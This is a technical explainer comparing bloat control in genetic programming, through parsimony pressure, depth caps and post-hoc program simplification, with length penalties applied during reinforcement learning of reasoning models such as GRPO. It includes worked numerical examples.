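# Simplifying after the fact versus penalising length during optimisation, in evolved programs and reasoning models

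## Why do evolved programs and reasoning models grow too long, and what are the two remedies?

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that evolves computer programs. It scores a population of candidate programs, then recombines or mutates the better ones to make the next generation. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The two methods have few mechanisms in common, but both tend to produce results longer than their tasks need, and practitioners in both fields use the same two remedies. One penalises length during the search or training, and the other shortens the result afterwards.

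### How programs grow code that does nothing

Genetic programming (GP) starts with randomly assembled programs. The system runs each one on a set of training cases (sample inputs with known correct outputs) and scores its fitness by how close its outputs come to the correct ones. It then picks parents at random, favouring fitter programs. Crossover replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of another, and mutation alters a random piece of a single program. The cycle repeats until some program is good enough or time runs out. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, describe the goal as a program that gets the training cases right and also generalises to other inputs.

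Most GP systems store a program as a tree, and the usual notation puts the operation first, so that (+ x 9) means x + 9. Take this program:

(+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9)))

The program (+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9))) always returns 4, as the single node 4 would. Five of its seven nodes belong to the branch (* 0 (+ x 9)), which is zero whatever x is. Code that can be removed without changing the output is called ineffective code, or introns in many genetic programming papers. Replacing (+ x 9) with a hundred-node expression would be a neutral change, meaning that it leaves fitness the same, and an ordinary fitness score does nothing to discourage it.

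Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Some growth is necessary, since a run usually begins with small random programs that must get bigger before they can fit the training cases. To measure how much of an evolved tree has no effect, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, ran genetic programming on five regression datasets with 100 programs, 100 generations and no cap on tree depth, and extracted the working part of each tree throughout the run. On average, the working part was two to three times smaller than the tree. When they also removed code that had only a small effect, the reduction reached 10 to 20 times, but the best programs got worse, so the larger figure overstates how much of the code had no effect.

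Any explanation of growth has to include selection, because the usual crossover moves code between programs without adding any on average. The expected mean size of the next generation is therefore Σ ℓ · p(ℓ), where p(ℓ) is the probability that selection draws a parent of size ℓ. Suppose half the population has 10 nodes and half has 30, for a mean of 20. If selection draws the larger programs 60% of the time, the expected mean rises to 22. Tackett's 1994 experiments, which Banzhaf and Bakurov review, fit this explanation. Growth was proportional to selection pressure, and bloat did not occur when the search did not use fitness.

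Researchers disagree about why longer programs should be selected more often. One old idea is hitchhiking, in which useless code spreads along with the useful code next to it. The protection theory holds that most crossovers and mutations do harm, so a program padded with ineffective code has more children that come through intact, because the change is more likely to land in the padding. According to the removal-bias theory, ineffective code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees, so replacing one of those with an average-sized subtree produces a bigger child with the same fitness. Another explanation relies on counting. Above a certain size, the share of programs with a given behaviour hardly changes, while the number of possible programs grows very quickly, so a search that has run out of improvements drifts towards longer versions of what it already has. The crossover-bias theory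 holds that swapping subtrees produces many tiny programs, which solve nothing, and this leaves the larger ones as parents. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and none is settled. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025), a theoretical study, lists only a few quantitative models of bloat and notes that a prominent one rests on three assumptions that hardly hold in practice.

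The idea that unused code protects working code from mutation has some experimental support. In the simulations of *The Struggle for Existence* (2023), programs with a long tail of unexecuted code did better than shorter programs running identical code, provided that each program could be mutated only once. The advantage disappeared when each instruction could mutate independently, because the extra code no longer shielded the working part. Banzhaf and Bakurov expected heavy crossover to cause more bloat, but found that heavy mutation produced larger trees. They attributed this to mutation being more destructive than crossover, a reasonable explanation but one they proposed after seeing the results.

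Growth is also weaker in newer systems, where a language model proposes the edits to the code. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such systems. On mathematical tasks, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times its starting length. On competitive programming problems, where the starting programs were already large, the ratio was about 1.0. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), extending the search from 45 to 200 model calls shortened the program from 80 lines to 59 and raised its success rate from 40% to 70%. But these searches were short. Pelleriti and colleagues' runs had 100 iterations each, compared with about 10,000 program evaluations in a run of Banzhaf and Bakurov's, and it isn't clear what a much longer search would do.

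### Why reasoning models write more

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers works on questions whose correct answer the trainer already has. The model samples several complete responses to one question. Each is a rollout, reasoning and answer together. A checker marks the final answer. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model this way, with 16 rollouts per question, one point for a correct answer and one point for the required format. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each rollout's reward with those of its group:

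advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens (word fragments) in the correct rollouts more probable and those in the wrong rollouts less probable. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

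This reward doesn't include length, but responses grow partly because longer reasoning solves more hard problems, and training reinforces what works. But Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, found that responses also lengthened on questions the model already answered correctly every time, where the advantages are zero. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of checking or doubt, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, though length grew more on the hard ones. They suggest that a habit learned on hard problems carries over to easy ones because one model handles both. The evidence is a correlation between word counts and length, but the zero advantages rule out the alternative that easy questions themselves reward longer answers.

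The way the loss is calculated can also make responses longer. Tang and colleagues began with a loss that sums over every token without dividing by the length of the response, which reinforces a long correct response more than a short one. They chose this loss deliberately because an untrained base model writes very short responses. Later it led to redundant steps and circular reasoning, so they switched to a loss that divides by length.

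Responses don't always get longer during training either. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, got shorter. Some of their early rollouts were long and repetitive and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so shorter responses may have helped the models finish. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing with plain GRPO, but grew without limit under the paper's own reward when its length penalty was removed. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when the model trained on log-probability rewards in domains without checkable answers, its chains of thought fell to 10 tokens and never recovered. In domains with checkable answers, the length dipped and then recovered. The paper has no complete explanation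 for this. Whether responses grow or shrink seems to depend on the reward and on how long the model's responses were at the start.

### Length that does work and length that doesn't

For a program the distinction is fairly clear, because one can remove the branch, run the program again and compare the outputs. This test is less clean for a reasoning text, because each sentence changes the probabilities of everything after it and a rerun without the sentence is a new sample, so researchers use statistics instead. Wu and colleagues count a response as redundant if it is far longer than the others in a group where every answer is correct. Tang and colleagues found that, in a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, a 32,000-token limit on response length gave much longer responses than a 16,000-token limit, with only a marginal gain in reward.

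How much of the length is useful also depends on the problem. The final *Ring-Zero* model has three modes, which average 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, they score 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4%. The first increase in length adds 22 points, and the second, of about 12,700 tokens, adds 0.6. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a harder contest for these models, the scores are 52.5%, 74.1% and 78.4%, so the second increase still adds about four points.

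The timing of the remedy matters because code that does nothing for the finished program may still have affected the search. It may have shielded the working parts, and *The Struggle for Existence* notes that unexecuted stretches are available as raw material for later mutations. Hesitation words in reasoning models are a rough parallel. They are wasted on an easy question, but may lead the model to try a second approach on a hard one. If the surplus helps the search, removing it early could do harm that removing it late would not. It is just as plausible that the surplus hinders the search, since bloated programs take longer to evaluate and mutations that land in dead code cannot improve anything. Simplifying the program at the end of a run would not undo that damage.

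### Two remedies, and where the comparison breaks down

In GP, the first remedy is parsimony pressure, any rule that makes larger programs less likely to be selected, such as subtracting from fitness for each node. The most common related method is a cap on tree depth. Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, found that combining a cap with parsimony pressure generally worked better than either alone. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of parsimony pressure is a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer responses.

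The second remedy is post-hoc simplification. Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, distinguish simplification from other ways of controlling bloat because it edits the program itself, while the others restrain growth but leave each program's structure alone. Simplification leaves the search unaffected only when it is applied to a finished program. If it runs during the search and the edited programs go back into the population, it changes the course of evolution and belongs with the mixed schemes.

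Shortening a reasoning trace is only loosely comparable to simplifying an evolved program. Deleting (* 0 (+ x 9)) from an evolved program shortens it permanently, and the genetic programming system that produced it is no longer needed. A reasoning trace is one of many outputs from a model that will stay in use. Cutting half the trace's sentences doesn't change the model, so its later responses will be as long as before. Making them shorter requires retraining the model.

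"After the fact" therefore has two meanings for reasoning models. It can mean editing traces, which helps whoever reads or stores them, or it can mean second-phase compression, which is further training that shortens the output of a model that can already solve the tasks. *Ring-Zero* shows how the first can lead to the second. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues sampled several rollouts per question, kept the shortest correct one and had the model strike out whatever it marked as redundant. They then trained the original base model on the edited traces, which is distillation, and this produced a model that wrote concisely. Unlike the edits to a program, this result was not permanent. They expected the old loss to make responses grow again, so they changed it for the next stage.

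This limits what evidence from GP can show about models. Exact simplification of a program includes a check that its outputs are unchanged. Retraining a model has no comparable check, since it can change the model's behaviour on any question. Second-phase compression is also a form of optimisation, and may well use a length penalty. For models, then, much of the dispute is about whether to push for shorter reasoning before or after the model has learned to solve the problems.

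### Capability, exploration and legibility

Comparing the remedies requires three measures. Capability is how well the program or model does its task, and it should be measured on both training cases and unseen ones because the two scores can differ widely. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on the hidden tests of a programming contest. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its score on the public tests had risen. For reasoning models, the usual measure is pass@1, the share of single responses that are correct, averaged over repeated samples (64 in *Ring-Zero*, 32 in Wu and colleagues' tests).

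Exploration is the search's ability to keep finding different candidates, some of which may be better. GP researchers often count the distinct trees in each generation, but this count can overstate diversity. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's high-mutation runs, nearly every tree stayed unique to the end, yet when they reduced the trees to their approximate working parts, only 15 to 25 out of 100 were distinct after 40 to 50 generations. For reasoning models, researchers commonly use policy entropy, which measures how varied the sampled outputs are. Wu and colleagues saw it drop quickly when they trimmed overlong rollouts during training, although the trimming affected only about 0.5% of responses. Entropy is an indirect measure of exploration, since it can also fall when the model has settled on a method that works.

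A program or a piece of reasoning is legible if a person can follow it. Size is the usual proxy for legibility, and most of the simplification schemes that Javed and colleagues survey measure complexity by counting nodes. For reasoning text, Tang and colleagues measure size and legibility separately, counting tokens for efficiency and having another language model compare pairs of traces for comprehensibility. That is a better measure of legibility than a token count, but it doesn't test whether human readers can follow the text. A short text can also be easy to read and still leave out steps that the answer needs (a failure of coverage) or misstate what the answer depended on (a failure of faithfulness). Evolved programs don't have the faithfulness problem, because people read the same code that the computer runs.

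## How is size penalised while the search is still running?

Genetic programming systems that cap tree depth usually follow a rule that Panait and Luke (2004) describe in *Alternative Bloat Control Methods*. If a new child's tree is more than 17 nodes deep, the system discards the child and puts a parent into the next generation instead. Some systems retry the crossover a few times before using a parent, and others raise the cap during the run as fitter programs appear.

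A cap of seventeen levels still allows very large trees. If every operation takes two inputs, a tree of that depth can hold 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 nodes, and below the cap a tree of 20,000 nodes has the same chance of breeding as an equally fit tree of 20. A cap on the number of nodes can be tighter, but the user has to guess the size of a solution before having one. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, pass on a rule of thumb, which is to estimate the smallest size a solution could have and add 50% to 200%.

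### Putting a price on each node

Linear parsimony pressure charges for every node. Selection uses an adjusted fitness:

f_sel(k) = f(k) − c · s(k)

Here f(k) is the ordinary fitness of program k, s(k) is its size and c is the parsimony coefficient. Suppose one program scores 90 with 40 nodes and another scores 92 with 100 nodes. The second program scores two points higher but has 60 more nodes, so it wins if c is below 2/60, about 0.033, and loses if c is above that. The right value of c depends on the problem. Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that a very small c does nothing about bloat, while a large one produces tiny, inaccurate programs.

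Panait and Luke object that c fixes how much fitness each node is worth, although fitness scores are usually ad hoc. Multiplying every score by ten makes the same c ten times weaker. Luke and Panait (2002) also argue in *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure* that the scale may be uneven. Going from 98 points to 99 may take far more code than going from 50 to 51, yet the penalty per node stays the same. The balance between size and fitness also shifts during the run. Once the leading programs all score between 91.9 and 92.0, a difference of ten nodes counts as much as the entire spread in fitness if c is 0.01. Size can then override the small fitness gains that are all the search has left to find.

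### Keeping size and fitness apart

Several methods never add size and fitness together, so they need no exchange rate between the two. They usually use tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random (seven in most of Panait and Luke's runs) and makes the best one a parent.

Lexicographic parsimony compares fitness first and uses size only to break ties, so its effect depends on how often programs tie. In the even-5 parity problem, a program must report whether an even number of its five inputs are on. There are 32 possible inputs and only 33 possible scores, so a population of 1,000 is full of ties. In symbolic regression, where the program is a formula fitted to data, nearly every program has its own error value and size rarely decides the comparison. A program does tie exactly with a copy of itself that has grown some ineffective code, but a small tournament will seldom draw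 both. Panait and Luke describe a fix in which programs are sorted into buckets by fitness and the smaller program wins within a bucket. The number of buckets then affects how strongly size is penalised, much as c does, because fitness differences within a bucket are ignored.

Double tournament first holds several tournaments on size, and the winners enter a final tournament on fitness. Even two entrants per size tournament create strong pressure towards small programs. If half the population is small and half is large, a large program wins a size tournament only when both entrants are large, so large programs make up a quarter of the finalists instead of half. The proportional tournament is milder. It holds a single tournament each time, and a weighted coin toss decides whether the winner is chosen by size or by fitness.

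Another approach treats size and fitness as two objectives and favours programs that no other program dominates, meaning that no other program is at least as good on both and better on one. But a one-node program that solves nothing also qualifies, because no program can be smaller. Panait and Luke's own variant decides some tournaments on fitness alone, to steer the search away from such small programs.

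### Rejecting large programs before they run

The Tarpeian method saves computing time as well as limiting program size. In each generation, it picks a random fraction of the programs that are larger than the mean and gives them a very low fitness without running them. It evaluates the rest as usual. If 400 of 1,000 programs are above the mean and the fraction is 30%, it skips 120 evaluations, all of them for larger programs, which take longer to run.

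Dabhi and Chaudhary see it as an advantage that the user doesn't need to know how big a solution should be. They also point out that a high fraction makes the method too aggressive, since it rejects large programs without checking whether they are any good. The penalty is also crude because a program one node over the mean is as likely to be rejected as one a thousand nodes over. The mean falls as the programs shrink, so there is nearly always something above it to reject.

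Size can also count at other points in the cycle. In Panait and Luke's Waiting Room method, new programs queue before they enter the population, and the smallest leave the queue first. Each generation, the system multiplies the queue values of the remaining programs by a number below one, so even a very large program may eventually enter. Their Death by Size method, which suits systems that replace a few programs at a time, selects programs to breed by fitness and programs to replace by size.

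### Setting c so that mean size holds steady

Covariant parsimony pressure returns to the linear penalty but recalculates c during the run. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived it from the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. Mann explains in *The Price Equation Since Price* that the equation is usually read as describing how selection and other factors change a population's average for some trait. Here the trait is program size.

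The argument is short. Suppose a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its adjusted fitness g, and crossover adds no code on average. The expected mean size in the next generation is then the mean of s · g divided by the mean of g. Since the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, this gives:

expected change in mean size = Cov(s, g) / mean(g)

Programs grow, in other words, when size and fitness go together. Now put in g = f − c · s:

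Cov(s, g) = Cov(s, f) − c · Var(s)

This is zero when

c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s)

For example, four programs have 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes and fitness scores of 4, 6, 5 and 9, respectively. Their mean size is 25, the covariance of size and fitness is 17.5 and the variance of size is 125, so c is 0.14. Without a penalty, the expected mean size of the next generation is 27.9. Subtracting c times size from each score gives 2.6, 3.2, 0.8 and 3.4, which keeps the expected mean size at exactly 25.

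The formula for c is also the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against size. So c is the average gain in fitness per extra node in the current population, and selection favours a program only if it is fitter than its size would predict. When larger programs tend to be less fit, c is negative and the rule rewards size, because it is designed to keep mean size constant, not to lower it.

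The same algebra gives the c needed for a chosen change d in mean size, c = (Cov(s, f) − d · mean(f)) / (Var(s) − d · mean(s)). To shrink the four programs' mean size from 25 to 24, c has to rise to about 0.157. Poli and McPhee report tight control of average size in their experiments, including runs where they let the mean grow in some phases and forced it down in others. Dabhi and Chaudhary say that a constant c gives only partial control. HeuristicLab, a software package for evolutionary search, generalises the rule slightly by computing Cov(s, f) and Cov(s, sᵏ), where the user chooses k. With k = 1, Cov(s, sᵏ) is the variance of s.

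The guarantee applies only to the expected mean size, so a real population will drift around it. It also requires selection in proportion to fitness. Tournament selection uses only rank order, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. And the mean can stay steady however much of the code is ineffective.

### How a length penalty works in GRPO

GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same question, so that group is its closest equivalent to an evolutionary population. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives the general form of a length-penalised reward as r = r̂ − ζ(L), where r̂ is the original reward and ζ(L) is the penalty for length L.

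Only differences within the group matter. If every rollout for a hard question runs to about 10,000 tokens, the penalty lowers all the rewards by about the same amount and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Long answers to hard questions therefore don't compete directly with short answers to easy ones. In GP, by contrast, every program in the population competes on the same tasks.

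The last step in GRPO's advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so once every answer in a group is correct, length alone determines the advantages, however small the penalty. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, at 400, 600, 800 and 1,600 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The rewards are 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.84. Their standard deviation is only about 0.046, so the advantages are +0.99, +0.55, +0.11 and −1.65. A penalty ten times smaller gives the same advantages, because both the differences and the standard deviation shrink tenfold. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the match isn't exact.) Panait and Luke saw size become the deciding factor in GP late in a run, when fitness scores had converged. With GRPO, the same thing can happen from the first step, on any question the model already finds easy.

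### The exchange rate inside a linear penalty

The simplest penalty is linear in length. For example, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracts 0.5 × length / maximum length from the reward. A correct answer at maximum length still earns 0.5, more than any wrong answer, so the penalty might seem unable to reward mistakes.

It can, because the model doesn't choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. It chooses, in effect, how long to reason, and the length changes its chance of being correct. Write p(L) for the probability of a correct answer with L tokens of output, and λ for the penalty per token. The expected reward is

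p(L) − λL

Cutting Δ tokens changes this by

λΔ − [p(L) − p(L − Δ)]

Shortening the output increases the expected reward whenever λ times the number of tokens saved exceeds the drop in the probability of being correct. For example, with the penalty from *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* and a limit of 16,000 tokens, saving 1,600 tokens offsets a loss of five percentage points of accuracy.

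The scores of *Ring-Zero*'s three modes show how much the right length penalty varies. On the 2026 AIME, going from the shortest mode to the middle one gained about 3.8 points per thousand tokens, and going from the middle to the longest gained 0.05. On the HMMT contest, that last step gained 0.34. A penalty λ of 0.1 points per thousand tokens would therefore favour the middle mode over the longest on AIME but not on HMMT. Raising λ to 4 points would favour the shortest mode on both, lowering accuracy by about 22 points. These figures are averages over whole contests, and the gains surely vary more between single questions.

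A linear length penalty works worst on very hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points, every thousand tokens loses one point, and the model solves a question 5% of the time with 8,000 tokens but never with 100. Stopping at 100 tokens saves 7.9 points in penalties and loses 5 points in reward on average. The penalty therefore favours a quick wrong answer on the questions where the model most needs practice.

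The coefficient c plays the same part in GP. Removing Δ nodes from a program improves its penalised score whenever c · Δ exceeds the fitness lost. Removing ineffective code loses no fitness, so any positive c is enough to favour it. The size of c matters only for code that does something, where c, like λ, can reward a shorter but worse result. In practice, λ is easier to interpret when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, because it is then the probability of success the developer will give up per token. A value of c is hard to interpret without knowing how the fitness score is calculated.

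On easy questions the pressure is stronger than this derivation suggests, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

### Cut-offs and target lengths

Hard truncation, the counterpart of a depth limit, stops a rollout when it reaches a maximum length set by the trainer, usually before it has given an answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) used a cap of 16,000 tokens, chosen so that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training. Whereas a GP system replaces an oversized child with its parent, a truncated rollout stays in its group with a low reward, so training pushes the model away from it.

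*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* gives truncated responses an accuracy reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer, while *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives them −1, on the grounds that truncation is a more severe failure. With zero, and leaving aside any other length term, a model that keeps reasoning until it is cut off does no worse than one that quickly gives a wrong answer. With −1, continuing beats a quick wrong answer only if the model is more likely to finish correctly than to exceed the limit, which gives it an incentive to guess on hard problems.

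Target-length rewards work in both directions. In the kind used to train the model L1, the prompt states a number of tokens and the reward falls with the distance from it:

reward = correct − λ · |length − target|

Above the target, each extra token lowers the reward by as much as it would under a linear penalty. Below the target, each extra token raises the reward, even if it is useless. This lets users ask the model for a short or long answer. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* provides coarser control with three prompts, for long, moderate and short responses. A correct answer loses a fixed amount of reward if it exceeds its prompt's threshold, which is half the maximum length for moderate and a quarter for short.

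The trainer can also set the target by difficulty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one such method, DAST, which penalises responses that exceed the token budget for a simple question and encourages longer responses to harder questions. The closest GP method is operator equalisation, which Dabhi and Chaudhary also cover. The user specifies how program sizes should be distributed, and the system accepts or rejects each child with a probability that depends on its size.

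### Penalising only correct answers

A correctness gate removes the reward for quick failure. The best-known version comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standardised length z is the response's length minus the mean length of the correct answers to that question, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. An answer of average length has σ = 0.5. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer scores above zero, so even a very long one scores higher than a wrong one.

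The sigmoid matters for that guarantee. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* also uses standardised length among correct answers, but without the squeeze, subtracting

α · (1 − e^(−αδ)) · z

where δ is the number of correct answers in the group. The middle factor makes the penalty stronger on easier questions, which is sensible. But z can get large. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, 14 correct answers of equal length and one far longer, z for the long one is about 3.7. With α at 0.3, that answer scores −0.11, less than the wrong one.

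Arora and Zanette's gate also lets the model trade accuracy for brevity. The expected reward is p(L) × (1 − α · σ(z)), where p(L) is the probability of a correct answer at length L, so shortening raises the reward if the increase in the bracket outweighs the proportional fall in accuracy. With α at 0.4, going from average length to one standard deviation below it raises the bracket from 0.80 to 0.89. The expected reward then rises slightly even if accuracy on that question drops from 90% to 81%. The gate does remove the incentive to shorten answers when the model has no chance of being correct, because the expected reward is then zero at any length.

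*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, a 2025 paper, objects to standardising length at all. Standardised scores are the same for answers of 400 to 1,600 tokens as for answers ten times longer, so the penalty doesn't reflect actual length. The paper instead uses a reward term of 1 + α / lengthᵞ, which is steep for short answers and almost flat for long ones. With α at 100 and γ at 1, shortening an answer from 500 tokens to 400 adds 0.05, while shortening one from 5,000 to 4,900 adds only 0.0004. Like the Tarpeian method, standardising also measures length relative to the group, so the longer answers are still at a disadvantage however short they all get.

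Any of these penalties can also make a correct answer less likely. If all the answers in a group are correct, the longest one's reward falls below the group mean, which gives it a negative advantage. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests an alternative, DRPO, which avoids this by weighting correct answers by length instead of changing their rewards. The weights are normalised among the correct answers alone, and the signal for each stays positive. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that gating, or penalising only correct answers, can make training more stable, and calls the reason an open question.

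### Penalising length only when the whole group is correct

A stricter gate looks at the whole group. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, adapted one from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The penalty applies only if every answer to the question is correct:

reward = correct − g · clip((length − median) / (maximum − median))

The gate g is 1 if all the answers are correct and 0 otherwise. The median and maximum are taken over the group's response lengths, and clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. If the median equals the maximum, there is no penalty.

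Take the four correct answers again, at 400, 600, 800 and 1,600 tokens. The median is 700. The first two answers are below it and keep their full reward of 1. The third is 100 tokens over, out of a possible 900, so it loses 0.11 and gets 0.89. The fourth is the longest and loses everything. The same four answers score quite differently under the other penalties:

| Length in tokens | Linear, 0.0001 per token | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | All-correct gate |
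|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1,600 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0 |

In GRPO, the all-correct gate's rewards become advantages of +0.66, +0.66, +0.40 and −1.72. The 800-token answer's advantage is still positive, despite its small penalty. Shortening an answer from 600 tokens to 400 earns no extra reward, so the penalty discourages longer answers rather than every additional token.

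If the 400-token answer had been wrong, the gate would close, the other three answers would each get a reward of 1, and the 1,600-token answer's advantage would be +0.58 instead of −1.72. Training would then reinforce the long answer rather than suppress it. The idea is that a mistake anywhere in the group suggests the question may need the extra reasoning.

This test is stricter for larger groups. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the rollouts are independent, four rollouts are all correct 66% of the time and eight are all correct 43% of the time. At 70% accuracy, eight rollouts are all correct 6% of the time. The harder a question is for the model, the less often the length penalty applies. This makes the penalty partly self-correcting, because it applies less often to a question if shorter reasoning starts to cause mistakes on it.

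But the penalty is severe on questions the model nearly always gets right. The 1,600-token answer gets an advantage of −1.72 when it is correct and the longest, and would have got −1.73 if it had been wrong and the other three correct, so being right made almost no difference. Anwar and colleagues used the reward in groups of eight to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and its accuracy fell on all three of their test sets. The gate therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep its capability.

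## How is a result shortened once the search has finished?

Once a run has ended, the user can compare each shorter version with the finished program and undo any deletion that does harm, which a penalty during the run does not allow. How much protection this gives depends on the comparison. Algebraic rewriting preserves the output on every possible input, while test-based deletion preserves it only on the tested inputs. Reasoning traces have no exact equivalent of either, so methods for reasoning models rely on weaker checks or none.

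### Rewriting by rules

A rule-based simplifier looks for patterns from a list and swaps each match for a shorter replacement. The rule A * 0 → 0 turns (+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9))) into (+ 4 0), and adding the constants leaves 4. Javed and colleagues give the example of (if (> a 0) b b), which returns b whether or not a is positive, so b can replace the whole expression. The simplifier doesn't need to run the program, because each rule holds for all values of the variables.

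Simplification is guaranteed to preserve a program's output only if each rule is correct for the system that runs the program. Many GP systems, for example, define division by zero to return a fixed number so that programs don't crash. If that number is 0, replacing x / x with 1 changes the output at x = 0.

The order of the simplification rules also matters. Suppose a program computes (x * 2) / 2 on whole numbers. One rule replaces x * 2 with x << 1, a bit shift that computers perform faster. Another reduces (a * b) / b to a. If the shift rule is applied first, the second rule no longer matches, and the program remains (x << 1) / 2 instead of being reduced to x.

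Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equivalent expressions into classes. As *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) describes it, the system finds every match for every rule, adds the new expressions, merges any classes shown to be equal, and repeats until nothing changes. It can then extract the smallest expression. In the example, x * 2 and x << 1 are in the same class, so the cancelling rule still applies and the result is x.

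The process may never finish, since some rules make the graph grow without end. *rEGGression* (2025) therefore describes the method with a time limit. Stopping early is safe because the expressions in each class are still equivalent, but it may miss a smaller one. Rockett (2020) points out in *Pruning of genetic programming trees using permutation tests* that no algorithm can find the simplest form of every expression anyway.

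In symbolic regression, equality saturation can also remove surplus fitted numbers. The formula a · (b · x + c) has three, but it can only describe straight lines, which need just two, as in p · x + q. De França and Kronberger (2023), in *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation*, found that the method usually reduced the fitted numbers to the minimum, and did so more consistently than SymPy, a general algebra package. According to *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), SymPy sometimes added fitted numbers. Rewriting could do this by, for example, expanding (x + 3)² into x² + 6x + 9, which replaces one fitted number with two, 6 and 9.

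### Deleting code and rerunning the tests

Simplification rules are harder to write for programs that use loops, text and several data types. *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) describes a method that doesn't need them. In Push, a language designed for GP, instructions take their inputs from stacks of values and put their results back, and an instruction that lacks an input does nothing. The only syntax rule is that parentheses must balance, so a program still runs after almost any deletion.

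Their procedure starts with a program that already works:

1. Run the program on every training case and record the errors in order.
2. Make a smaller copy. In 80% of steps, delete one or two random pieces, where a piece is an instruction, a constant or a whole block in parentheses. In the other 20%, pick a random piece and remove the parentheses inside it.
3. Run the copy on the same training cases.
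4. If every error is the same as before, keep the copy. Otherwise, go back to the previous version.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, 10,000 in their experiments.

Comparing the errors one by one is stricter than comparing totals, because a deletion could fix one case and break another while leaving the total unchanged.

Ten thousand simplification steps require as many program runs as ten generations of a population of 1,000. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues consider that reasonable for a search that lasts hundreds of generations (*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, 2017). They simplified programs evolved for 24 introductory programming problems, and on most of them the average program size fell by at least half.

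The result varies between runs because the deletions are random, and the procedure can get stuck. If two instructions cancel each other out, deleting only one changes the output, so the procedure has to delete both in the same step. A program of 100 pieces has 4,950 possible pairs. If half of the deletions take two pieces, 10,000 steps include about 4,000 attempts at a pair, which gives roughly a 55% chance of deleting the right one. The procedure can't remove three instructions that cancel only as a trio unless they share a block.

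Helmuth and colleagues tried four variants that might escape such dead ends. All four switch instructions off without erasing them. Two can switch some back on later, and two can replace an instruction with one that does nothing. The replacement helps because a Push program can use the count of instructions waiting to run as a value, so an instruction may have to be present even if its effect is irrelevant. The original procedure still gave the smallest programs on average, though the differences were slight. It was also the only one that could delete parentheses, which count towards size.

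### What the tests leave open

Take a program that returns 0 if x is above 100 and x + 1 otherwise:

(if (> x 100) 0 (+ x 1))

Suppose the training cases are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The program returns 2 to 11, and so does (+ x 1) alone. A test-based simplifier that tries the shorter version will keep it, cutting the program from eight nodes to three. No algebraic rule allows this change, because the two programs differ whenever x is above 100. For example, at x = 150 the long version returns 0 and the short one returns 151.

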